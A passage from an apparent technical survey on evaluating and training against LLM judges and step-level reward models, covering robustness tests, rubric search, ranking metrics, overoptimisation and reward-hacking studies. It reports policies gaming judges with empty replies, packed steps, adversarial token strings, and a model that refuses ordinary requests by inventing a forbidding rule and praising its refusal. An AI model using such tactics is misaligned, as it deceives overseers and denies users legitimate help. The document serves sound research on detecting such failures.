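Both judges' scores are stable under rewording. Their results on broken logic are uneven, and the result for mismatched questions is also unclear. According to the paper's text, a mismatched question sharply lowers Skywork's scores, with changes clustered around −0.8, but hardly affects Qwen's. In the paper's summary table, reproduced above, Qwen's scores change more than Skywork's. The text and table contradict each other on which judge does better, so this result is best set aside until someone repeats the test.

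The false assumption in the paper's printed example is a remark that two numbers are both greater than 20, followed by the original calculation. A judge of correctness should penalize the remark, but there is less reason for a judge of value, which predicts success, to do so, because the solution may well still reach the right answer. Skywork's small drop of 0.15 could therefore be partly correct behaviour for a judge of value.

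Changing the numbers in the question is a better test of both, since a solution that uses the old numbers is now wrong by either standard. Skywork's score fell by only 0.45 on average, but this may understate the effect, because a solution that started at 0.3 can lose at most 0.3. Low starting scores can't explain why Qwen's score fell by only 0.07 when the question was removed. Its score fell by 0.85 on average when the numbers changed, so it had usually scored the original solutions highly. Qwen seems to have judged many solutions without using the question much. This is dangerous in an agent's judge, because an agent can take a series of sensible steps towards something nobody asked for.

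The way Tiwari and colleagues checked their edits may also have made the judges look slightly steadier than they are. GPT-4o verified every edit, but people reviewed only those that changed a score by more than 0.5. A rephrasing that accidentally altered the mathematics was therefore more likely to be caught if it changed the score by that much.

The method is easy to adapt to agents. In the shopping-cart run, a developer could write three versions of the request, in which the function should return `None`, 0, or an error message, and have the judge score the same run against each. The agent's edit returns 0, so only the version that asks for 0 should get a high score. Rewording the agent's comments should not change the score. But passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. When the same team trained a policy on scores from a smaller Skywork model, the policy still learned to exploit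 the judge's bias toward certain styles.

### Writing the rubric from labelled runs

Developers usually write a prompted judge's rubric by hand, read some bad verdicts, and revise the rubric. Quinn and colleagues automated this process with a method called RubricForge, which changes the rubric's text but not the judge model.

The search begins with a generic rubric like those people commonly write. The judge uses it to score a small batch of runs whose true outcomes are known. A language model then receives the rubric, the runs that the judge got wrong and their correct labels, and writes a revised rubric. Its instructions are to describe signs that an observer could see in a run and not to mention the reward. If the new rubric agrees with the labels on a separate validation set at least as often as the best one so far, it joins a pool from which later revisions start. Finally, the developer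 freezes the rubric with the highest agreement. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of the database, the search took 208 judging calls.

The resulting rubric for τ-bench has five criteria. The agent must authenticate the customer, verify the order, fulfil the request with the customer's explicit confirmation, use its tools without errors, and communicate clearly. The final test covered 62 runs, ten of them successful, on tasks that the search had not used. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model served as both agent and judge.

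| Judge | Successes passed (of 10) | Failures passed (of 52) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 2 | 9 | 72.6% |
| Generic rubric with four labelled examples | 3 | 17 | 61.3% |
| RubricForge | 2 | 6 | 77.4% |
| Fail every run | 0 | 0 | 83.9% |

Quinn and colleagues emphasize the drop in over-crediting, where the judge passes a failed run. They describe the drop as about half, but it was a third, from nine runs with the generic rubric to six with the other. The two rubrics disagreed on three runs, all of them failures that only the generic rubric passed. One was the flight booking. In another, the agent explained how much the customer would save by downgrading but never made the change.

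These three runs are weak evidence that the new rubric separates successes from failures better, because it could just be stricter. The generic rubric passed 11 runs, nine of them wrongly. If three of those 11 were failed at random, all three would be wrong passes about half the time. Quinn and colleagues report that the difference in accuracy isn't statistically significant (p = 0.248). Each judge also missed eight of the ten successes. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, RubricForge passed 22 of 47 failed runs and the generic rubric passed 23.

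The last row of the table points to a problem with the search. RubricForge maximizes agreement with the labels, and most of the labels are failures. On the validation set, the winning rubric agreed with 20 of 26 labels, but a rubric that failed every run would have agreed with 22. A longer or luckier search could have found such a rubric and selected it, so the agreement score is also subject to Goodhart's law. A developer can avoid this by giving successes and failures equal total weight, or by requiring the rubric to pass a minimum share of the successes.

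The method is still useful because it turns about a hundred labelled runs into criteria that a person can read, edit and reject, which a fine-tuned judge doesn't offer. But the criterion the judge cites isn't always the real reason for the failure. In the flight booking, the payment was wrong, but the first criterion to fail was authentication. Removing one criterion at a time showed that only the one about fulfilling the request clearly mattered, and even that changed the accuracy by a single run.

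RubricForge judges whole runs against a known outcome. To induce a rubric for steps, the developer would need labels for individual steps, which are much harder to get.

### Ranking within a task and across tasks

Developers often summarize a judge's quality as the correlation between its scores and the true labels over a large test set. This correlation can be high even when the judge is useless for choosing between candidate steps. In a constructed example, an agent has three candidate next steps on each of two tasks, one easy and one hard.

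| Task | Candidate | True chance of success | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Easy | B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Easy | C | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Hard | D | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Hard | E | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hard | F | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The correlation over all six candidates is 0.96 because the judge's scores separate the easy task from the hard one. Within each task, however, the judge ranks the candidates in reverse order, so a search that follows it would take the worst step every time. Separating the tasks doesn't help the agent, because it only chooses between steps on the same task.

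The problem also occurs with real judges, in a milder form. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Choosing the highest-scored answer achieved 21.0% of the gain over random choice that always choosing the best answer would give. The highest-scored answer was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

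The reason is that differences between questions accounted for 81% of the variance in the labels and 74% in the judge's scores. The labels came with the dataset, and Landesberg cautions that they are only a proxy for quality. On mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, the gap was smaller, with correlations of 0.38 overall and 0.30 within a problem. Selection on these problems captured 30% of the possible gain.

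Obviously bad candidates in a test set can hide this weakness. When Landesberg added answers from a model instructed to be unhelpful, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured gain from 21.0% to 67.2%, but the judge was no better at choosing among the reasonable answers. Agents rarely propose absurd next steps, so developers should test the judge on candidates the agent actually produces.

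The exact figures for chat answers shouldn't be applied to agent steps. But the distinction applies more strongly to agents, because a run adds another level at which scores can vary. They can differ between tasks, between early and late steps of the same run, and between alternative actions at the same point. A developer who selects complete runs needs a judge that ranks attempts at the same task, while one who searches within a run needs a judge that ranks the actions available at a single point, and should measure the correlation across those actions.

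### Ties and pairwise comparison

Some of the loss came from tied scores. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so two answers to the same question got the same score 67% of the time. If the four answers are really worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge scores them all the same, the choice is random and yields 0.74 on average.

Averaging several scores per answer breaks most ties but improves accuracy only slightly. On 500 of the questions, Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times. The share of questions with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, while accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%. In a simulation, rescoring only the top two answers in close cases achieved nearly the same accuracy with 7.7 calls per question instead of 20.

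When there were only two answers to choose from, asking the judge which was better worked much better than scoring them separately. Over 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. With four answers, the evidence is mixed. On 3,741 questions for which GPT-5 had compared some of the pairs, ranking the answers by these comparisons captured 51.3% of the possible gain, compared with 20.7% for ordinary scores. But pairwise judging did worse than ordinary scores in a stricter test, in which the judge compared every pair among the four. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% with pairwise judging and 26.2% with ordinary scores, while GPT-5 captured 68.6% and 79.8%. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because the stricter test used only 100 questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5, and GPT-5's ordinary scores did far better in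 it than in the main study. A developer should therefore test pairwise judging with the number of candidates the agent will have.

### What the top-scoring candidate is worth

Even a good judge overrates the candidates it selects, because of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. The size of the effect is easy to calculate if each candidate's score is its quality plus an independent error, with quality and error both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

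If a judge's score is the sum of a candidate's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score among 16 candidates averages about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Because quality and error have equal spreads, half of that score is error on average, and the winner's true quality averages about 1.25.

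| Candidates | Top score | True quality of the winner | True quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

With this kind of error, choosing from more candidates still produces a better winner, but the winning score overstates how good the winner is, by more as the number of candidates grows. The same happens when a developer tries 16 rubrics on one small validation set and reports the best rubric's agreement with ground truth.

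The winner captures 1.25/1.77, or 71%, of the gain a perfect judge would achieve. The correlation between score and quality in this model is also 0.71. When quality and error are normal, the captured share of the gain equals the correlation within the task, whatever the number of candidates. This rule gives a quick way to interpret a judge's test results. Landesberg tested five judges on 500 of the questions, and their results come close to it.

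| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within a question | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The rule can fail badly when its assumptions don't hold. In a pilot with 24 questions and four answers from the same model to each, the correlation within a question was 0.29, but selection captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. The sample is tiny, but this setup is the closest to ordinary best-of-N, in which one policy produces all the candidates. Developers should therefore measure the captured gain directly when they have enough labels.

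### A test before use

To test the judge, the developer should draw a random sample of runs from the agent it will score and have people or an automatic check label each step. The runs should then be split into one set for writing the rubric and another for testing it, with all attempts at the same task in the same set. Otherwise the judge may do well because it has already seen the task. Steps from the same run also tend to share the same errors, so 200 steps from 20 runs give a less precise estimate of the judge's accuracy than 200 steps from 200 runs. Landesberg handles the equivalent problem by resampling whole questions when calculating the margin of error.

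Labelling only the cases in which the judge seems unsure can give worse estimates of averages than labelling cases at random. When Landesberg gave priority to questions on which the top two scores were close, the variance of the estimate rose by 20% with a quarter of the questions labelled and doubled with half labelled. A small gap between scores was a poor sign of where the judge's choice did harm.

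The next task is to count separately how often the judge accepts bad steps and how often it rejects good ones. Suppose that people label 1,000 steps and find 100 bad ones. The judge accepts 30 of the bad steps and rejects 45 of the 900 good ones. Its accuracy is 92.5%, but accepting every step would score 90%. The separate error rates are more useful, since they show that the judge misses 30% of bad steps and rejects 5% of good ones. Of the 115 steps it rejects, 70 are bad, so a person who checks its rejections will find that about two in five are good steps.

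The developer should then break these rates down by the kind of step, by its position in the run and by whether the agent claimed success. An overall rate can hide the fact that a judge is reliable on file edits but misses nearly all false reports. Rates from small groups are imprecise. Even if the judge catches all 30 bad steps in a group, its true rate of missed errors could be nearly 10%. If the judge will select among candidates, the test also needs several candidates per task so that the developer can measure the correlation within a task, the share of ties and the captured gain.

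Some steps get no score because the run is too long for the judge or the judge's output doesn't follow the required format. How the developer treats these cases can change the result. RubricForge counts a malformed verdict as a failure, which prevents accidental passes but makes some good runs look bad. Landesberg's comparison of the five judges left out questions with a missing score, at most 14 of the 500. Leaving cases out is safe if they are few or resemble the rest, but whatever makes a run long often makes it fail too, so leaving out long runs can skew the result.

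Suppose a judge scores 900 of 1,000 runs and passes 630. Its pass rate is 70% if the developer ignores the 100 unscored runs. Even if every verdict is right, the true success rate could be anywhere from 63% to 73%, depending on how the unscored runs ended. Labelling a random 30 of them would narrow this range considerably.

### Correcting the judge's average

Once a random sample has labels, the developer can use it to correct the judge's average over all the steps:

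corrected average = average score of all steps + average of (label − score) in the sample.

Suppose the judge's scores average 0.80 over 20,000 steps, and in a random sample of 200 steps the labels average 0.09 less than the scores. The corrected average is then 0.71. The margin of error depends mainly on how much the judge's errors vary. If they have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the sampled steps come from different runs, the 95% margin is about ±0.055. Averaging the 200 labels without the judge would give a margin of about ±0.063, so a mediocre judge adds little. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin falls to about ±0.028, and the developer would need roughly five times as many labels to match it without the judge.

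Landesberg uses a more general version, which replaces the raw score with a prediction of the label and gives more weight to cases that were less likely to be sampled. With labels for all 5,000 questions, the estimated captured gain was 21.0% (95% interval 18.8% to 23.2%). With labels for a random 10%, it was 23.2% (17.3% to 29.1%), which was still precise enough to show that the judge was better than chance but far from good.

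Calibration, a related correction, converts each score into the average label at that score. Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses it to correct comparisons between whole systems. The basic method fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. If 70% of steps that score 0.9 are good, the curve converts 0.9 to 0.7. Such a curve can't put a lower-scoring candidate ahead of a higher-scoring one, so it doesn't make the judge better at choosing. When Landesberg applied it to the five judges, their overall correlations rose by about 23% on average, but the captured gain fell by 0.3 percentage points.

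The two corrections also differ in how they affect the winner's score in a selection. In the best-of-16 example, the judge's errors average zero over all candidates, so the correction to the average is also zero, and the winner's inflated score stays at 2.5. A calibration curve would correctly lower it to 1.25. But only about 4% of candidates score that high, so a random sample of 200 would contain about eight of them, too few to estimate that end of the curve precisely. A developer who uses the judge for selection should therefore also label some of the winners.

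## What agents learn when the judge's score is the target

The tests described so far measure a judge on runs the agent already produces. When a developer trains the agent on the judge's scores, or keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates, the runs shift towards whatever the judge overrates. A judge that is wrong about one step in twenty before training can be wrong about almost every run afterwards.

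### How the true score rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human ratings, which would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against those. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and fell.

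They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two (logarithms are natural from here on). For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The gain in true score closely followed these curves:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how fast the judge's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the judge and the method. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-N gives the following.

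| Candidates | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2. Overshooting the peak loses little in this example, since a thousand candidates still keep 95% of the best possible gain, and the gain disappears only at about 24 million candidates. With the normally distributed errors of the previous section, the winner's quality never fell. It falls only if the judge's error grows faster than the score among the top candidates, as can happen in the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

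With the same α and β, the curve for reinforcement learning peaks much later, at d = e³, or about 20. This doesn't make training safer, because the two methods have different coefficients in practice, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that training moves the policy much further for the same gain. Best-of-N is also limited in how far it can diverge, since even a million candidates produce a divergence of only 13, while training has no such limit. Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing the divergence, which raised the judge's score at a given distance but not the true score.

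Later work found the same pattern with language models as judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference and trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores, from 0 to 9, for whole replies. These models then served as judges for training policies. When the judge gave its score without reasoning first, every policy came to exploit it. During training, most policies reached the judge's top score while their reference score dropped. Larger judges delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak in the reference score, but no size prevented the drop, and neither did a penalty on the divergence.

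The formulas are curves fitted to scores of whole replies. A developer can expect the true score to peak and then fall with a step judge too, but can't calculate a safe number of candidates or training steps without measuring the true score.

### Errors with a heavy tail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the divergence penalty can fail if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high score while staying almost identical to the starting policy and becoming no better.

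To see how, suppose that a reply's error is independent of its quality. The policy changes only a share ε of its replies, and there it gives replies that the judge overrates by at least 1/ε. The average score then rises by at least 1, however small ε is, and average quality stays the same. The cost in divergence is

ε log(ε/p) + (1 − ε) log((1 − ε)/(1 − p)),

where p is the share of the original replies that the judge overrates by that much. The table compares a heavy tail, in which the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, with a normal distribution that has a standard deviation of 1.

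| Share of replies changed | Overrated by at least | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.37 | 5 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.08 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.01 | 500 |

With normal errors, the penalty for the same gain in score grows as the policy concentrates on fewer replies, so the policy does better to improve many replies a little, which also raises quality. With heavy-tailed errors, that penalty shrinks instead, and any fixed penalty eventually becomes negligible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso tested existing reward models for heavy tails and found errors consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

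A judge that scores each step between 0 and 1 can be wrong by at most 1 on any step. But if the step scores are added together, the total has no upper limit as runs get longer. Bounded scores also fail if worthless replies can get the top score. The experiments with step judges found both problems.

### What each rule for combining step scores pays for

In the earlier example, padding a broken run with harmless steps raised the sum and mean of its scores but not the minimum. In training, the policy can go further and stop solving the problem altogether. Suppose a judge of correctness gives the following invented scores to three replies to a mathematics problem. The first reply solves the problem in four steps that score 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.90, where the 0.60 is for a step that is correct but awkward. The second is a single sentence saying that a solution will follow, and it scores 0.98.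 The third has eight steps of sensible planning, each scoring 0.95, and no calculation.

| Rule | Full solution | One empty sentence | Eight planning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.35 | 0.98 | 7.60 |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The full solution never gets the highest score. Summing the step scores favours the reply with the most acceptable steps, and every other rule favours the reply with the fewest claims that could be wrong. A judge that only looks for errors has no basis for marking down a reply that leaves the problem unsolved.

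Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, observed both outcomes in training. They trained their judge on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues. On ProcessBench, the usual test, its average F1 score for finding first errors was 57.5, slightly above the best earlier result the paper cites. They used this judge to train three Qwen2.5 policies on about 8,000 competition problems.

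With summed scores, the credit for a step is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. In one published example, the first three steps of a reply plan a solution and the next six carry it out with several mistakes. The planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six solution steps received negative credit, even a correct one that scored 0.90, because wrong steps came after it. Training on such replies makes planning more likely and calculating less likely, and the policy learned to describe a solution without working it out. Training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the average on five benchmarks was around 30%, compared with 39.5% before training.

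The paper's remedy, PURE, bases credit on the lowest step score. Every step up to the worst one gets that step's score as its credit, and later steps get none. In practice, PURE uses a smooth version that multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), so low scores count most and a smaller T brings the result closer to the true minimum. In the paper's example, all nine steps then received negative credit, with the largest penalty for the first incorrect step. The rule still penalizes sound planning for a later mistake, as an outcome reward would, but it removes the reward for stretching out the plan.

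The table gives the average accuracy on the five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 39.5% |
| Ground truth only | 48.3% |
| Judge only, minimum rule | 49.3% |
| Judge, plus ground truth on 10% of problems | 53.3% |

On one benchmark, the runs that used the judge needed about 30% as many updates as training on ground truth alone to reach the same accuracy. But at update 270 of the judge-only run, the judge's score rose while accuracy fell sharply, because the policy had begun to send empty replies or phrases such as "Thank you." The table lists results for the best saved version of each policy, so it doesn't show this decline.

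Cheng and colleagues attribute the empty replies to the judge scoring each step from only the question and the text so far, so the score can't account for whether the reply ends there. A high score for a polite opening is reasonable if a solution follows and becomes an error only when the policy stops there. The equivalent for a coding agent is to open the right file and end the run.

Another variant failed differently because of how the researchers compared replies. They initially subtracted the other replies' average score per step from the score of each step in a reply. If that average is 0.2 and two replies each total 0.8, a reply with two steps is left with 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, while one with six steps is left with −0.4. The policy learned to avoid the blank lines that separated steps and wrote whole solutions as one step, which defeats the purpose of a step judge even if the solutions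 are right. Subtracting the average token by token removed this incentive.

Adding ground truth to the judge's reward probably helps, but by less than the headline figure. On AMC23, a test of only 40 problems, the mixed reward scored 82.5% and the two pure rewards 60.0% each. Without AMC23, the averages are 46.0% for the mixed reward, 45.4% for the judge and 45.3% for ground truth. For the two other policies, however, the mixed reward led by 2.5 to 3.5 points even without AMC23.

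Ground truth can be a flawed target too. In a run where Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the judge's score, some long, repetitive replies passed the answer check because they ended with the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates of the first such replies. Counting these replies as wrong helped little, because the policy switched to repeating itself in slightly different words, which the repetition measure didn't detect.

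### A judge trained without labels

If empty replies were unavoidable when judging step by step, another judge used in the same way should lead to them too. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* provides such a judge, which learns from solutions without correctness labels. A language model reads a batch of solutions in which each step before a proposed first error is marked with a plus sign and the error itself with a minus sign. The model's probabilities for these signs show how plausible the proposed error positions are, and training adjusts the judge to propose plausible ones. For comparison, the researchers trained a second judge from the same base model on the same solutions, using human labels.

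They used each judge to train three policies under PURE's minimum rule, with three runs for each combination.

| Policy | Judge trained on human labels | Judge trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked at about update 30 | Hacked at about update 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacked before update 50 | No hacking seen in 532 updates |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacked after several hundred updates | No hacking seen in 532 updates |

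The policies also hacked the two judges in different ways. Under the judge trained on human labels, they collapsed to empty or nearly empty replies, which received about 0.65, enough under the minimum rule to beat any solution whose worst step scores 0.6. Under the other judge, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct and relevant opening step and stopped. For example, when asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only the two equations to solve and scored 0.99.

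To find the cause, the researchers had the unsupervised judge label the solutions, then trained a new judge on these labels with the ordinary supervised method. A policy trained on the new judge didn't produce empty replies either, but packed a complete solution into one long step. So the pattern of the labels seems to matter more than the training method. This gives some reason to hope that choosing labels well will help, although the researchers have not worked out which feature of the labels makes the difference.

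Their results also weaken two conclusions from PURE. Adding ground truth on 10% of the problems didn't reliably delay the hacking, and in one run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the human-label judge it came earlier. Hacking under a judge alone also doesn't seem inevitable, though it might still have appeared after 532 updates. Update counts aren't directly comparable between the two papers because Cheng and colleagues used half the learning rate in their judge-only runs.

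How well a judge finds errors doesn't establish whether it is safe to train on. Two policies completed their training on the unsupervised judge without any sign of hacking, even though its F1 scores on ProcessBench average 48, well below the 57.5 of the judge in PURE.

### High rewards on problems the policy cannot solve

Rewording hardly affected the judges that Tiwari and colleagues tested with edited solutions, but that stability did not carry over to training. The researchers trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 2024 problems of AIME, a hard competition for high-school students, with a judge's score as the only reward.

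As in the earlier tests, the reward was the last step's score for the Skywork judge and the lowest step score for the Qwen judge. Under the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork judge, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%. Under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to 0%, because the policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

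The Skywork run produced elaborate solutions. To test whether any of the higher score reflected better mathematics, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. If the policy had gained points by writing in a style that the judge overrates, rewording should remove those points.

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
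| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| Trained policy, as written | 0.641 |

Training raised the judge's score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the removed part to style and the rest to content.

The first part of this reading is fairly convincing, although the comparison lacks a reworded version of the untrained policy's solutions. Rewording may lower scores by a few points whatever the policy has learned. This is unlikely to explain most of the drop, since in the earlier tests rewording lowered the larger Skywork judge's scores by only 0.02 on average. Attributing the remaining 57% to content is riskier, because a longer solution with more formulas keeps both when reworded and could still be wrong throughout.

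The flat accuracy curve doesn't show that the judge prevented learning. One year of AIME has 30 problems, so 3–4% is about one solved problem. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters can solve almost none of them, and training with a perfect judge might not have changed that. The reward curve is stronger evidence, because a judge that estimates the chance of success should have kept giving scores near zero to solutions that almost always failed. In PURE, the policies could solve many of their training problems from the start, and the judge did improve accuracy before the hacking began.

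Tiwari and colleagues also attacked the judges directly by searching for strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) that raise the scores of wrong solutions. They used eight solutions for the search and eight others for the test. A string of 100 tokens raised the average score given by the small Skywork judge from 0.305 to 0.924. The average from the larger Skywork judge rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the average from the Qwen judge fell from 0.287 to 0.245.

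The Qwen judge was the most robust of the three by this test, yet within 100 updates it gave a perfect reward to an empty sentence. The attack had to leave the wrong solution in place, so the minimum rule still counted the solution's worst step, whereas the policy could omit the solution entirely. A developer who only tests whether bad text can be made to score well would miss this failure, and should also score replies that stop too early.

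### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to exploit than one that scores immediately. Experiments by Liu and colleagues seem at first to confirm this. They trained judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the reference model's reasoning as well as its scores. Policies trained with these judges kept improving by the reference model's standard, and improved especially fast after 700 to 1,000 updates.

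When the researchers read the replies, they found that the best-scoring policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to mislead the judge. It declined ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. All of the roughly 100 replies they inspected followed this pattern. The reference model, much larger than the judge used in training, also gave these replies high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn against the pattern.

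The deception also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that the policy hadn't trained on, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's replies with those of a fixed opponent. The policy won about 90% of the comparisons in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and close to OpenAI's o3, both far more capable models, but it scored 39.1% on difficult technical requests. A second policy, trained on a judge that compared pairs of replies, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the technical requests. It also relied on misleading the judge.

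This result shows a limit of the over-optimisation curves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's design treats a large model as the truth, so it can reveal only errors that the smaller judge makes and the large one doesn't. Here both scores rose together while the replies became useless, so a plot of the two would have looked like a success. On creative writing, scoring the replies with GPT-4.1 as well wouldn't have revealed the problem either. But OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the reference model, so the study doesn't show whether a judge from another company would have detected it.

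A further experiment suggests why the reference model shared the error. When Liu and colleagues trained the reasoning judges without the reference model's reasoning, the resulting policies earned undeserved high scores only from the judge they had trained on, and the reference score fell as before. Judges trained on that reasoning probably learned its blind spots too. They match the reference more closely, which helps only if the reference is right.

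Agreement between judge and reference, measured before training, did little to predict whether the policy would exploit the judge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9, yet training against them produced opposite curves. Giving the larger judge a rubric for each request, written by the reference model, raised its agreement to 89.7, but the policy still exploited it.

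This is limited evidence about step scores, because the judges scored whole replies to general requests rather than an agent's steps. The researchers had also fine-tuned the judges, whereas most developers only prompt theirs. An agent's judge can at least check what the agent writes against what its tools returned. But prompted judges may be fooled too, because the reference model and GPT-4.1 weren't fine-tuned for this task and both accepted the replies.

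### Which errors spread to new tasks

Not all of a judge's many errors do lasting harm. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied which ones a policy learns. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in 814 runs, to answer factual questions from memory or to abstain.

When a judge rewarded a single wrong answer, the policy memorised that answer for that question and didn't get worse on others. But when a judge was wrong about a whole type of question, the error spread to new questions of that type. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the policy then refused to answer 98% of new questions of this type. The loss wasn't visible in overall accuracy or the overall abstention rate, because these questions were a small part of the test.

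Their models answered single questions, so applying this to agents requires a further, plausible assumption. A judge that wrongly rejects one database query does little damage. But a judge that wrongly rejects nearly every query that returns nothing may teach the agent to stop checking whether records exist, even though its overall error rate could be the same.

An agent can also stop taking a type of step that the reward ignores. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support agent whose reward combined how well its answers were supported with how much they covered. Early versions of the agent almost stopped consulting the company's knowledge base. The researchers added a bonus of 0.2 × p × q, where p measures how well the evidence supports the answer and q is the share of relevant sections that the agent retrieved. Multiplying by p keeps the bonus small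 when the agent retrieves every section but makes unsupported claims. Retrieval increased, and false claims fell modestly. The researchers kept the weight small because they capped the total reward at 1. With a large weight, a mediocre answer would reach the cap through retrieval alone, and the agent would have no reason to improve it.

A judge's leniency may be a warning sign. *RANGER* (2026) trained a retrieval agent that follows links through a graph, and compared judges with 8, 24 and 128 billion parameters. The smallest judge gave the highest scores in training and produced the worst agent, which did worse than an existing method. The largest judge was the strictest, but its agent was only slightly better than the one trained on the middle judge. The paper suggests that the agent may have exploited the small judge's errors, but doesn't test this. A simpler possibility is that a judge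 that rates most paths highly gives training little to distinguish good paths from bad ones.

If a developer leaves a run out of the training batch whenever the judge fails to return a usable score, a bad run can avoid its penalty. A policy can then gain by writing things that confuse the judge. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026), a method for training agents that call tools, removes this incentive by giving such cases a score of 0, the lowest possible. It also overrides the reward when the agent skips a required tool call, so that a well-written summary can't earn a positive reward without the evidence behind it.

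Training on a model's scores can still help. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) kept the model, data and algorithm fixed and changed only the reward. With a sparse reward, only about 6.5% of the groups of attempts gave a useful training signal. A reward built from retrieval measures alone fixed this but didn't improve performance on the task. Adding a rubric drawn from experts improved retrieval in both settings tested, and the gain appeared on three measures separate from the training reward. In one check, a panel of models that hadn't seen the rubric rated the final answers against reference answers. Liu and colleagues' results make agreement among models weaker evidence than it once seemed, but this panel had reference answers to check against.

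### How often current models exploit a flawed score

In the experiments above, small models learned to exploit a particular judge during training. Developers today usually start from a large model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning elsewhere and may already have learned to exploit judges. Gray Swan, an AI security company, published a comparison on 1 December 2026, according to the news site Albeu. It covers 25 scenarios in which an agent can score well without completing the task by exploiting a loophole. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates.

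| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
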